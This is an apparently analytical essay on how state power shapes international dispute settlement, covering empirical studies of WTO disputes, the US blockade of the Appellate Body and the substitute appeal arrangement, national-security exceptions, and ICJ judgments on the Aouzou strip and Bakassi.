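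The economist Chad Bown doubts that assumption in *Participation in WTO Dispute Settlement*. He cites his earlier work with Bruce Blonigen on American anti-dumping petitions, in which US firms ask for extra duties on imports they say are priced unfairly low. Between 1980 and 1998, petitions were more likely to end in duties when the exporting country had little capacity to retaliate. If weak states suffer more than their share of violations, they file too few disputes even when they file in proportion to their trade.

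Nobody has a list of all the violations that went unchallenged, so Bown compared the countries that took part in known disputes with those that were affected but stayed out. A barrier often hurts exporters in many countries, and when one of them complains, the others can join as co-complainants or as third parties, which may put arguments to the panel without bringing a case. Using customs data on the products at issue in 54 disputes from 1995 to 2000, he identified 865 instances in which a disputed measure hurt a WTO member's exports. The member complained in 89 of them, joined as a third party in 65 and stayed out in 711. The United States complained in 20 of the 29 disputes that affected it, and the EU in 18 of 35. South Africa was affected by 19 disputes and Turkey by 17, and neither took part in any.

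Bown then estimated how strongly various characteristics predict taking part. Exporters with more exports at stake are more likely to do so. With the value of those exports held constant, an average exporter has a 2.7 percent chance of becoming a complainant, and the chance about doubles if it buys an extra 10 percentage points of the respondent's total exports. That is a large increase, since the average exporter in the sample bought only 2.9 percent. Richer exporters are more likely to complain, and exporters that depend on the respondent for aid are less likely to. An increase of one standard deviation in aid dependence halves the 2.7 percent chance, although the statistical evidence for this effect is weaker than for the others.

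An affected exporter may stay out of a dispute to save money rather than because it is weak. WTO rules normally require a state that removes a barrier to remove it for everyone, so the exporter can wait for somebody else to win. This strategy can fail, as it did when South Korea challenged an American safeguard on welded pipe while South Africa, Turkey and Venezuela stayed out. In 2002 the United States settled by enlarging the quota for Korea alone. The three that stayed out got nothing, and neither did the EU and Japan, which had joined as third parties.

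Bown acknowledges that his method shows who joins a dispute somebody else has started, but not how many disputes never start. Sattler and Bernauer tried to get closer to that by examining every pair of WTO members that traded with each other between 1995 and 2003, nearly 10,000 pairs counting each in both directions. Most of these pairs had no disputes, and they looked for what distinguished the ones that did.

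Their strongest result, which they call gravitation, is that large economies sue and get sued more than their trade volume would suggest. Large economies make and buy more kinds of goods, and winning access to a large market is worth more. This effect involves no bullying. They also found that pairs of more unequal economies are less likely to have a dispute, regardless of whether the complainant or the respondent is larger. In their more elaborate model, one standard deviation more inequality raises the chance that a pair has no dispute from 73 to 86 percent at an average level of trade, and from 48 to 71 percent at the highest level.

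Sattler and Bernauer suggest that countries with very unequal economies handle their disputes outside the WTO, where the larger state can extract concessions or the smaller one gives up for fear of reprisals. Either would be what Jackson calls power-oriented diplomacy. But they infer this from missing cases, because their data don't cover what happened outside the WTO. The inference also depends on separating the effect of the economies' size from the effect of the inequality between them, which is hard to do because both are calculated from the same GDP figures.

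### What happens before a ruling

Of the 491 disputes from 1995 to 2006 in Sattler and colleagues' data, 226 ended without a panel. If the bargaining formula is roughly right, many of these should be settlements that reflect the expected ruling.

In a series of papers from 2000 onwards, the political scientists Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt graded the outcomes of GATT and WTO disputes by whether the respondent made full, partial or no concessions. They found that full concessions were more likely when the parties settled early. They argue that the prospect of a ruling encourages the respondent to settle, and that the ruling itself adds little once it arrives.

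This is the best statistical support for the idea of bargaining in the shadow of the law, but it too has a selection problem. Respondents presumably settle the disputes in which conceding is easy and fight the rest, so early settlements would look generous even if the threat of a ruling had no effect.

Power seems to matter at this stage too. Sattler and colleagues found that the larger the complainant's economy is relative to the respondent's, the less likely the complainant is to ask for a panel. They think the respondent's market may be too small to justify the expense of a panel. The same pattern would also appear if small respondents gave in during consultations.

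### Whether the barrier comes down

A government can announce that it has complied and then introduce a different barrier with the same effect. In *Developing Countries as Plaintiffs and Defendants in GATT/WTO Trade Disputes*, Bown (2004) therefore used trade data instead of official statements. He examined 64 disputes from 1978 to 1998 in which a developing country complained about a barrier to its exports, and compared the respondent's imports of the disputed product in the year before the complaint with its imports three years after the dispute ended.

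Imports grew in only 31 of the 64 disputes. The success rate rose from 16 of 37 disputes under the GATT to 15 of 27 under the WTO. Bown suggests that the improvement may reflect the complainants' greater leverage rather than the new procedure. On average, the complainant bought 0.95 percent of the respondent's exports in the GATT disputes and 2.22 percent in the WTO disputes. Developing countries had this extra leverage either because they chose their targets more carefully or because they had opened their own markets and so had more access to withdraw.

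Leverage is associated with success in these data. Complainants that gained trade bought 2.12 percent of the respondent's exports on average, against 0.89 percent for those that did not. In Bown's main regression, each extra percentage point is associated with about 4.9 percentage points more growth in the disputed imports. This evidence is fairly fragile, because the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level and loses significance when Bown adds a variable for whether the dispute took place under the WTO. The evidence is stronger in a simpler test of whether imports grew at all, which includes the same variable. His larger study of disputes from 1973 to 1998, which includes rich complainants, also found that the capacity to retaliate predicts how much the respondent opens its market.

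Bown also estimates that a finding of guilt raises the chance of any growth in imports by about 32 percentage points. (His text puts the effect on the amount of growth at 0.75 percentage points, but the units in his tables imply about 75.) So rulings help complainants beyond what their own power achieves, at least when they are developing countries that pursue a case to the end. The evidence for this was weak in the larger study.

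### Whether rulings enforce or inform

States might break a treaty to gain by cheating or because they honestly disagree about what it requires. Sattler and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart. If panels mainly clarify the law, disputes over complicated rules should often reach a ruling and then end, because the ruling has answered the question. If panels mainly add pressure, disputes that matter to powerful domestic lobbies should continue after the ruling, because the lobbies remain.

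They modelled each dispute as three decisions: whether the complainant asks for a panel, whether the respondent complies with the ruling, and whether the complainant starts a further case over compliance. In the model, governments make each decision with the later ones in mind. The researchers treated tariffs and quotas as legally simple, and farming as the most politically sensitive sector.

The results favour enforcement. Disputes over complicated measures did not end once a panel had ruled, and respondents complied less often with rulings on agriculture than with rulings on advanced manufacturing. The raw numbers on compliance are striking:

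| Measure in dispute | Respondent complied | Respondent did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 74 | 2 |
| Tariffs and quotas | 17 | 4 |
| Several measures at once | 33 | 31 |
| Technical barriers, such as product standards | 14 | 34 |
| Anti-dumping duties | 5 | 30 |
| Subsidies | 1 | 16 |

These differences fit the steel and cotton cases, since a government can usually remove a safeguard more easily than a subsidy. The figures are only a rough guide, because a measure that hurts several exporters can be counted several times. The steel tariffs had eight complainants, so they probably account for eight of the 74 successes. If safeguard cases are excluded, the compliance rate falls from 55 to 38 percent.

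Power also matters, as expected. Respondents were more likely to comply when the complainant had the larger economy, and less likely when the complainant relied more on exports to them than they relied on exports to it. The trade dependence result holds with or without the assumption that governments look ahead. The economic size result appears only with that assumption, and is significant only at the 10 percent level.

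The United States and the EU account for 89 of the 117 refusals to comply, partly because other members sue them so often. The complainant brought a further case over compliance in only 37 of the 117, and at that stage neither side's power predicts anything. Sattler and colleagues suspect that weaker complainants had already dropped out because they foresaw having to force a much stronger state to comply.

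### Who tries again

A complainant whose complaint achieves nothing can file it again. This should suit poor countries, since it needs no market power and most of the legal work is already done. In *The WTO Dispute Settlement Mechanism*, Böhmelt and Spilker (2013) searched disputes from 1995 to 2009 for cases in which a complainant brought the same dispute again, against the same respondent and under the same agreements. Their statistical method corrects for the fact that only states that have filed once can file again.

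Böhmelt and Spilker found that complainants were substantially less likely to refile when the respondent was the more powerful side. The states most able to enforce a ruling themselves are therefore also the most likely to return to the WTO for another. They think weaker states are afraid to refile, because a second complaint embarrasses the respondent further and risks antagonising a strong state that has already shown it won't give way. But the pattern would be the same if weaker states simply expected the respondent to ignore the next ruling too. The difference matters for reform, because protection from reprisals would help only the complainants that are afraid.

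### Where the studies disagree

The studies agree reasonably well that the ability to retaliate helps. It predicts which countries join a case, which get trade opened and, less firmly, which get compliance. The studies also agree that rich countries dominate the caseload in large part because their trade is larger and more varied.

The studies disagree about whether legal costs keep poor countries from filing complaints. If costs are the obstacle, subsidised legal advice, which the Advisory Centre on WTO Law in Geneva already provides, would solve much of the problem. Bown's finding that richer exporters complain more often supports this explanation. So does work by Guzman and Beth Simmons, who found that poorer states file fewer complaints and aim them mainly at rich respondents, where presumably the most money is at stake. Sattler and Bernauer found no such effect once they had accounted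 for trade and economic size. Part of the difficulty is that researchers can read GDP as a sign of a legal budget, a varied economy or raw power. The number of delegates a country keeps at the WTO is a more direct measure of legal capacity, but it predicts nothing in either Bown's study or Sattler and Bernauer's.

The other disagreement is over whether rulings accomplish much. Busch and Reinhardt graded concessions and found the largest in early settlements, while Bown measured trade and found the largest gains after rulings against the defendant. Grading concessions can miss a barrier that returns in another form. Trade figures leave out compensation in other sectors and can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the dispute. Both findings could be true, and neither method shows what would have happened if the same dispute had ended at the other stage.

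### Power when states write the rules

All this research takes the rules as given. Richard Steinberg, a scholar of law and politics, argued in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) that the place to look for power in the trading system is in how the rules are made. Consensus formally gave every member a veto over the rules. But Steinberg argued that in practice the United States and Europe drafted the important texts among themselves and small groups of allies, then made it very damaging for anyone else to refuse.

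His main example is the end of the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO. The United States and the European Community joined the new organisation and withdrew from the old GATT agreement, which ended their obligations under it. To keep guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets, developing countries had to join as well and accept the whole package, including new agreements on services and on patents and copyrights that many of them had resisted. In terms of the bargaining formula, the two powers lowered every other country's breakdown payoff before asking for its consent.

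If Steinberg is right, a panel can rule impartially on a treaty that favored powerful states from the start, and no study of disputes would detect that bias. The bargain wasn't entirely one-sided, since developing countries obtained, as Bown notes, a phase-out of textile quotas, some limits on farm subsidies, and the end of the respondent's veto.

In *Why do some international institutions contain strong dispute settlement provisions?*, Allee and Elsig (2015) scored the strength of dispute procedures in 589 preferential trade agreements signed between 1945 and 2009, on a scale from 0 to 9. These agreements give their members better market access than outsiders get. An agreement earns points for providing arbitration or a standing court, letting the complainant choose the forum, preventing a deadlock over who chairs the panel, setting time limits, allowing sanctions and applying the procedure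 to every subject in the treaty. More than half of the agreements scored zero.

The best predictor of a high score is depth, or how much the agreement requires its members to change their policies. Allee and Elsig measured it by whether members abolish nearly all tariffs and whether they make commitments in six further areas, such as investment and public procurement. The shallowest agreements have less than a 1 percent chance of scoring 7 or more, and the deepest have more than an 80 percent chance. The natural explanation is that states with more to lose from cheating want better protection against it. But a strong procedure may also make governments willing to promise more. Allee and Elsig argue against this that negotiators settle the content of an agreement before they turn to disputes, but negotiators may well know what sort of procedure is coming.

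Agreements between rich and poor countries are about twice as likely as others to have very strong dispute settlement procedures. We would expect the opposite if strong states avoided tribunals. Allee and Elsig think both sides have reasons to want strong procedures. The weaker state gets a check on its partner. The stronger state has chosen its partner and knows that enforcement will still depend partly on which state can hurt the other more. It has also had more influence over the obligations, so, as Steinberg's argument implies, it has less to fear from a court that applies them.

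The evidence about particular powers is weaker. Agreements with the United States appear to have stronger dispute settlement procedures, but the result disappears under some statistical methods, and agreements with the EU show no such tendency. These results therefore conflict less than they first seem to with Koremenos's finding that a superpower's signature made no difference to delegation. Agreements among Asian states had stronger procedures than average, contrary to the common view that Asian governments dislike formal litigation.

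### How far this applies to security treaties

Trade is unusually easy to study this way. Customs offices record what crosses a border, so researchers can tell who a barrier hurt and whether it was removed. Even so, disputes are rare enough to be hard to analyze statistically. Only 230 of Sattler and Bernauer's roughly 64,000 yearly observations of country pairs contained a dispute. Arms treaties produce far fewer formal disputes, and governments that break them try to hide it, so researchers have no arms-treaty equivalent of Bown's list of 865 affected exporters.

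The measure of power doesn't carry over to an AI treaty either. A share of exports is a sensible guide to how much a tariff would hurt, but it is little help in judging the power of a state that might answer a violation by building weapons or using force. No arbitrator can cap that response at the level of harm the violation caused.

Allee and Elsig's result on depth would be their most useful one for treaty designers if it held beyond trade, because it suggests that states will accept strong dispute procedures when they make serious promises. They believe that their agreements are varied enough to be informative about other subjects, but they also cite earlier research showing that trade institutions are more likely than security institutions to have any procedure for settling disputes. A deep security treaty may require a state to open its military sites or give up a weapon, and its government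 may refuse to let outsiders judge such matters however much it values the treaty.

Delay is also more dangerous under a weapons treaty than under a trade agreement. When the American steel tariffs ended after 21 months, the EU had about as much leverage over the United States as when they began. A state that spends 21 months building a forbidden weapon may be permanently stronger by the time a panel rules against it, which is the most serious form of Fearon's commitment problem.

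## The blocked WTO Appellate Body and the substitute appeal system

The WTO disputes in those studies date from years when a losing state could delay a ruling but couldn't stop it. Since December 2019, a losing state has usually been able to stop a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the appeal.

### How one member emptied the court

Appellate Body judges served four-year terms, renewable once. The Dispute Settlement Body fills vacancies by consensus, so a single objection prevents an appointment. The drafters reversed the consensus rule for adopting rulings but kept it for appointing judges. This looks like an oversight, because they let the Director-General appoint panelists when the parties can't agree, but gave nobody a similar power for the Appellate Body.

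The Obama administration used the gap in 2016, when it refused a second term to a South Korean judge whose rulings it disliked. The Trump administration began blocking all new appointments in 2017, and the block has continued since, according to RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*, including under the Biden administration. By the end of 2018 only three judges remained, the number needed to hear an appeal. Two of their terms expired on 10 December 2019, and the last judge's term ended in November 2020.

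At nearly every regular meeting of the Dispute Settlement Body, WTO members propose to start choosing new Appellate Body judges, and the United States refuses. It refused for the hundredth time on 25 September 2026. By 24 November it had refused 102 times, and Colombia was speaking for 132 members in support of the proposal, according to the WTO.

Those members have never tried to appoint judges by outvoting the United States. The WTO's founding agreement lets its General Council vote when consensus fails, and some lawyers have argued that the Council could appoint judges that way. But the legal basis is doubtful, because the Dispute Settlement Understanding gives the task to a body that must act by consensus. The members presumably also fear that the United States would ignore the new judges or leave the WTO.

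### The American complaint and the replies

Under the Understanding, rulings cannot "add to or diminish" members' rights and obligations. The United States argues that the Appellate Body repeatedly exceeded this limit. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) calls the limit vital to American sovereignty, because Congress never approved the rules that the judges added. In October 2026, the United States gave members a list of 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

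The best-known example is "zeroing". Suppose a foreign firm charges 100 at home and makes two sales in the United States, one at 90 and one at 110. Dumping means selling abroad for less than at home, and on average this firm isn't doing that. The US Commerce Department counted the first sale as 10 of dumping and the second as zero instead of minus 10, which gave 10 of dumping on 200 of sales, a margin of 5 percent. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing, even though the WTO's anti-dumping agreement doesn't mention the practice and requires panels to accept a government's reading whenever the text permits more than one.

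A national legislature that dislikes a court's reading of a law can change the law. WTO members can hardly ever do this, because changing or reinterpreting the treaty takes a consensus or a very large majority, and the states that benefit from a ruling have no reason to help. Reverse consensus took away the losing state's veto, which had been the only practical political check on the judges. On this view, members' only remaining check was to refuse to appoint new judges.

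The United States also has procedural complaints. In a 2020 report, its trade office objected that the judges missed the 90-day deadline for appeals, reviewed facts, treated their earlier rulings as binding precedent, and kept deciding cases after their terms ended.

Some of this is persuasive, especially on zeroing. But a judge applying a vague treaty must choose some reading of it, and the losing side can nearly always call that reading a new obligation. Horn and Mavroidis would say that filling such gaps is part of what states want from a tribunal. Colombia's group replies instead that members have a legal duty to fill vacancies as they arise, and that talks about reform are no reason to stop hearing appeals.

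It's also unclear what would satisfy the United States. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a decision that restated the limits the United States said the judges had ignored, including the deadline and the ban on adding obligations. The United States rejected it, arguing that judges who had ignored the rules once could ignore them again. A paper it circulated in July 2023 contained no proposals, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026). By April 2026 the United States was telling members to reflect on whether a reformed system was possible. If it wanted better judges, it would probably have named its terms by now.

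### An appeal into the void

The Understanding bars members from considering a panel report for adoption until any appeal is over. That made sense when appeals took a few months. The Appellate Body now has no judges, so an appeal never ends and the report never takes effect. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void".

On 26 March 2024, China asked for consultations over the Inflation Reduction Act, the Biden administration's 2022 climate law. The law gave clean-energy projects a bonus tax credit if they used only American steel and iron and a minimum share of American manufactured components, which rose from 40 to 55 percent for most projects. The United States blocked China's first request for a panel that July but couldn't block the second, and the Dispute Settlement Body set up the panel on 23 September, according to WTTL's *China Complaint on US EV Rules*.

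*Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), a paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, reports that the United States did not contest that the bonus broke the rules. Its only defence was that WTO law lets a state protect public morals, and that China's industrial policies offended American ideas of fair competition. The panel rejected this defence on 30 January 2026. Members of the US government had described the law in economic rather than moral terms. Projects with foreign steel still received the basic credit, which was inconsistent with a moral objection to that steel, and the steel rule also shut out Japan, Canada and the EU.

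The panel said that the United States should withdraw the bonus by 1 October 2026, according to PV Tech's *US defends IRA domestic content bonus after China scores WTO win*. AFP's *US appeals WTO ruling in dispute by China over clean energy subsidies* reports that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, called the ruling "absurd". The United States appealed on 23 February. The Dispute Settlement Body was due to consider adopting the report the next day, but its chair removed the item from the agenda because of the appeal. At the same meeting, the United States blocked the appointment of judges for the 95th time, according to Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026).

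None of the later steps can now begin. The United States has no deadline to comply, and China can't ask for a compliance review or for permission to retaliate. (The United States did end one of the measures China had challenged, a tax credit for electric cars, but it did so in a 2025 budget law, before the panel had ruled.)

Naidu thinks the void also affected how the United States argued. It could have defended the law as a conservation measure, which the trade scholar Todd Tucker considered more plausible, but it didn't need a good defence because it could appeal into the void. Naidu overstates the ruling, though, in describing a prohibited subsidy regime worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The estimates behind that description cover all of the law's energy subsidies, and the panel condemned only the bonus.

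States have now appealed more than thirty panel reports to the Appellate Body even though it cannot hear appeals. According to Naidu, developing countries filed more than half of these appeals. Such appeals have also affected the United States. In 2023 China used one to block a ruling that the United States had won against Chinese retaliatory tariffs.

The option to appeal also affects cases where nobody has appealed. A panel reported in July 2026 on Türkiye's measures against Chinese electric vehicles, and Türkiye and China have asked members to postpone considering the report until 17 December while they talk. India and Taiwan made a similar arrangement over Indian tariffs on electronics. Under the draft decision that the United States supported in April 2026, either side could later ask for adoption by reverse consensus, unless the other appealed first. These governments are still bargaining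 over reports that could be adopted, but both sides know that the loser can block adoption by appealing.

### Who judges a claim of national security

Some American objections would remain however well the Appellate Body's judges did their job. Article XXI of the GATT allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". Members disagree about how much of this exception the words "it considers" cover. If they cover all of it, a state can win its case simply by citing security.

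A panel first ruled on the security exception in 2019. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on their way to Central Asia, and Ukraine complained. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its security claim, and the United States, a third party, took much the same view. The panel held that it would decide whether an emergency existed and whether Russia had acted during it. Russia could decide what its essential interests were and what it needed to do to protect them, as long as it acted in good faith and the measures had some plausible connection to the emergency. Russia won under this test because its relations with Ukraine had plainly been in crisis since 2014, and neither side appealed.

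WTO panels took the same approach when they ruled against the United States in December 2022. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye had challenged the 25 percent steel and 10 percent aluminium tariffs that President Trump imposed in 2018. The United States argued that a worldwide glut of metal was weakening industries it needed for defence. The panels held that an emergency in international relations had to be comparable in gravity to war, and that the glut was not. The United States appealed to the blocked Appellate Body the following month and said it would not let the WTO review its security decisions.

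The American position has some merit. A government that believes its survival is at stake won't give way because three trade experts disagree, so a ruling against it mostly damages the tribunal. The treaty's wording, "it considers", also supports the position, and an injured state could still seek compensation for lost trade without a finding that anybody broke the rules. But almost any industry has some military use, and the steel tariffs applied to Norway, a NATO ally. If a state's word were enough, it could escape nearly any promise in the treaty by calling its tariff a security measure. The Russian case suggests a workable compromise in which judges examine the circumstances and leave the choice of response to the state. This approach has been tested mainly in an easy case, though, and the United States rejected it in the harder one.

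Since December 2024 the United States has proposed a formal interpretation under which panels could only note that a state had invoked the exception. Naidu points out that three-quarters of the members could adopt this without a consensus, and calls it a viable move. To reach that majority, about 125 members, the United States would have to win over most of the 132 that oppose it on Appellate Body appointments, so the proposal seems unlikely to succeed soon.

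### The substitute appeal system

Article 25 of the Understanding lets the parties to a dispute agree to arbitration. The European Union and a group of other members used it to create a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which they notified to the WTO on 30 April 2020, according to the European Commission's *Interim appeal arrangement for WTO disputes becomes effective* (2020).

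Participants promise in advance not to appeal against each other to the Appellate Body while it cannot hear cases. Before a panel's report becomes public, the side that wants to appeal asks the panel to suspend its work and takes the case to three arbitrators, drawn at random from a standing pool of ten. They aim to decide within 90 days. Their award binds the parties without a vote, so neither an objection nor a missing judge can hold it up, and the usual rules on compliance and retaliation then apply. The participants choose the pool by consensus, so one of them, but no outsider, could in principle block appointments as happened with the Appellate Body.

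Cambodia became the 62nd member of the substitute appeal system in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Members include China, Japan, Brazil, the United Kingdom, and the EU and its member states. The United States is not a member, and India, Indonesia and South Korea were not among the participants that signed Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026).

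The members account for 60.4 percent of world trade, but the system covers a smaller share because both sides of a dispute have to be members. If members traded with outsiders and with each other in proportion to their size, only about 36 percent of world trade (0.604 squared) would be between two members. Some of that is trade inside the EU, which doesn't produce WTO disputes.

The first appeal award under Article 25 was issued in July 2022, outside the arrangement, which Türkiye had never joined. Türkiye was suing the EU over steel while the EU was suing Türkiye over medicines, and the two agreed to arbitrate any appeal in either case. The EU largely won the medicines case and told other members that the procedure was a "functional and efficient alternative", according to *Comments by WTO Members on the First Article 25 Arbitration Appeal* (2022). The deal fits the argument that states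 accept tribunals when they expect to bring cases as well as defend them.

In December 2022 the arrangement's arbitrators gave their first award, against Colombia's anti-dumping duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Members consider request for panel to examine Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* records that three years later Colombia was still telling members it expected to comply soon. The second award came in July 2025 and went mostly against China, in an EU complaint about Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing in other countries. China is powerful enough to have refused any appeal system, so its willingness to be bound by this one is better evidence for the arrangement than the fries case.

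The arrangement has produced only two awards in five years, but it should mainly affect settlements. In 2020, during a political quarrel, China put duties of 80.5 percent on Australian barley, and Australia challenged them at the WTO. Both countries belonged to the arrangement, so China could not have blocked a ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. In April 2023, when the panel's report was close, Australia suspended its case in return for a quick Chinese review of the duties, and China lifted them that August. The prospect of a ruling seems to have helped bring about the settlement. But relations had also improved after Australia changed its government in 2022, and we can't tell from this case alone which mattered more.

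### Filings and reform talks

WTO members filed 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 in 2024 (MLex, *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says*, 2026). That is the most since 2019 but far below the average of 37 a year in the WTO's first five years. Six of the 13 concerned President Trump's tariffs (*2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019*). The complainants in those six knew that the United States could block any ruling by appealing it to an Appellate Body that cannot hear cases, so they must have wanted something other than enforcement, perhaps a public finding or a better legal case for their own retaliation.

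Attempts to repair the system have gone badly. In 2022 ministers set 2024 as the deadline for restoring dispute settlement. A Guatemalan diplomat, Marco Molina, ran the talks until his government reportedly dismissed him in February 2024. His successor made some progress, but members missed the deadline. When ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, they discussed WTO reform in general for a day and failed to adopt even a work plan. Dispute settlement was a "footnote" there, according to Seun's *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*.

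Since then, members have mostly discussed how to conduct the talks. In September they agreed that they needed to relearn the system's history. In October the United States objected to the chair's summary of members' positions, according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026). The post gives 2028 as the next target for an outcome on wider reform. One idea under discussion would make panel reports final. Losing parties could then no longer block rulings by appealing them, and the Appellate Body would not have to be revived. But the change needs the consent of the United States, which would be bound by rulings it can now escape.

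Like the United States, the EU seems to be using the talks as leverage. It has said it will discuss dispute settlement "when the conditions are right", which Naidu reads as a way of tying the issue to the subsidy rules the EU wants. African governments would like the court restored first.

### Who has gained leverage

Despite the blockade, panels still form automatically. What happens after they rule depends on which WTO members are in the dispute, so not every dispute is again handled as it was under the GATT.

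| Situation | What the loser can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides belong to the interim arrangement | Appeal to arbitrators, whose award is binding | EU against Colombia (fries) |
| One side is outside, but they agree on arbitration for the case | The same | EU against Türkiye (medicines) |
| No agreement, and the loser appeals | Stop the ruling indefinitely | China against the United States (tax credits) |
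| No agreement, and the loser does not appeal | Nothing, since members adopt the ruling by reverse consensus | EU against the United States (olives) |

A country that loses a WTO case can choose not to block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can't hear appeals. In the dispute over American duties on Spanish olives, the United States let the rulings stand, and in late 2025 members authorised the EU to retaliate, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*. But a country that can choose which rulings to accept will presumably accept the ones that do it little harm.

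A lawsuit does not improve a weaker state's bargaining position if its opponent is sure to appeal, just as it would not if the opponent were sure to disobey the ruling. Brazil may soon face this problem. In November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel on the new American duties (one of 25 percent on most Brazilian goods and another of 12.5 percent), though Brazil can get the panel by asking again. If Brazil then wins, the United States can appeal. In the cotton dispute, Brazil's leverage came from permission to retaliate, but the United States could now block such permission by filing a notice of appeal.

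The blocked Appellate Body has probably hurt countries of Brazil's size the most in their disputes with the United States. They are large enough for authorised retaliation to hurt, but retaliating without authorisation exposes them to a response from a much larger country. Antigua has lost less because it could never make much use of its permission to retaliate. The EU has partly protected itself with a 2021 law that lets it retaliate when an opponent appeals to the blocked Appellate Body and refuses arbitration. This restores a penalty, but the EU decides for itself when to apply it, and the law deters other countries only as far as they value access to the EU's market.

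The United States has also given something up, because states it sues can leave a case unresolved by appealing the ruling to the blocked Appellate Body. But it has other ways to get what it wants. Years after it won a WTO case against Indonesia's import licensing, it still had concerns about Indonesia's compliance. In April 2026 it told WTO members that it was now looking to a bilateral trade agreement, signed that February, in which Indonesia had promised to address those concerns.

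## Judgments without enforcement: the International Court of Justice and the South China Sea

Judgments of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, bind the losing state, but the winner gets very little help in enforcing them. A state that wins at the WTO may at least get permission to retaliate. The ICJ can hear almost any legal dispute between states, including disputes over territory and the use of force, in which a government usually loses far more by giving way than it would by removing a tariff.

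### How a state comes under the Court

States can consent to the Court's jurisdiction in three ways. They can sign a special agreement that sends one existing dispute to the Court. They can join a treaty with a clause that sends future disputes about the treaty to the Court. Some 300 treaties have such a clause, according to *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (Llamzon, 2007). Or they can file a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has filed one. Lawyers call this third way "compulsory jurisdiction", although no state has to file a declaration.

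A special agreement requires the respondent's consent after the dispute has begun. Treaty clauses and declarations let a state sue an unwilling opponent. A weaker state needs that option if the Court is to improve its bargaining position. Of the 105 cases Llamzon counts as filed by December 2004, 19 came by special agreement and 75 relied on a treaty clause or a declaration.

The share of states that accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction has fallen. In 1947, 34 of the 57 UN members had accepted it (Posner and Yoo 2005, *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*). Iceland's declaration in February 2026 brought the total to 75 (ASIL, *International Law in Brief*), which is under 40 percent of today's members. Britain is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that accepts it.

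Many declarations also contain exceptions. Iceland refused to appear when Britain sued it over fishing limits in 1972. Its new declaration (reproduced in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database) applies the exceptions in the law of the sea treaty to any law of the sea dispute. Iceland can also withdraw the declaration by giving notice.

### What follows disobedience

The UN Charter obliges members to comply with the Court's judgments in their own cases. If the loser does not comply, Article 94 lets the winner turn to the Security Council, which may recommend or order measures to enforce the judgment. The Council has never done so (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025, *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*). Such measures require a Council vote, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto them to protect itself or an ally.

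So a state that wins its case has to find its own leverage. In 1949 the Court held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged British warships in the Corfu Channel. Albania refused to pay compensation, so Britain withheld Albanian gold recovered from the Nazis. The two countries settled only in 1992, after a change of regime in Albania.

Garay and colleagues want other states to be able to help enforce judgments. They argue that a state owes compliance with a judgment to all states, not just the winner, because the Court offers an alternative to war. Any state could then take countermeasures against one that disobeys, for example by suspending obligations it owes to that state. This would help a small winner with powerful allies. But governments that avoid confronting a great power over their own judgments seem unlikely to confront one over another state's judgment, and powerful states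 would still be better able to use countermeasures than weak ones.

Their proposal responds partly to the Court's recent trouble with interim measures, which are temporary orders meant to preserve the situation until the final decision. The Court issued eight such orders in the year to July 2024, compared with ten in its first fifty years. Russia, Israel and Myanmar have largely ignored orders in cases brought by Ukraine, South Africa and The Gambia. Compliance is hard to secure in these cases because some of the orders required a government to stop fighting before the Court had decided the case.

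### Libya and Nigeria give up territory

In 1973 Libya occupied the Aouzou strip, a large band of desert in northern Chad. Chad's army, with French and American help, drove Libyan forces out of most of the north in 1987 but failed to hold the strip. Two years later the two governments agreed to seek a political settlement and to go to the Court if they couldn't reach one.

On 3 February 1994 the Court ruled for Chad by 16 votes to 1. It held that a 1955 treaty between Libya and France, then Chad's colonial ruler, had already settled the boundary. Only the judge Libya had appointed for the case dissented. In April, Libya signed a timetable for withdrawal, and its last troops left at the end of May while UN observers watched.

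Nigeria was a less willing respondent. Its troops had moved into Bakassi, a peninsula on the border with Cameroon whose inhabitants were mostly Nigerian and whose waters held fish and possibly oil. Cameroon filed a standing declaration on 3 March 1994 and sued on 29 March. Nigeria, which had filed its own declaration in 1965, complained that Cameroon hadn't warned it of the new one, but the Court held that Cameroon didn't have to. In October 2002 the Court awarded Bakassi to Cameroon, based largely on a 1913 agreement between Britain and Germany.

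Nigeria had about eight times as many people as Cameroon and already held most of the peninsula. Its government initially objected to the ruling. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, then helped the two presidents set up a joint commission to carry it out. In June 2006 they signed the Greentree Agreement, with Britain, France, Germany and the United States as witnesses. It required Nigeria to withdraw its troops within months and gave Nigerian residents special protection during a transition. The Nigerian Senate called the handover illegal in 2007, but the government completed it in August 2008.

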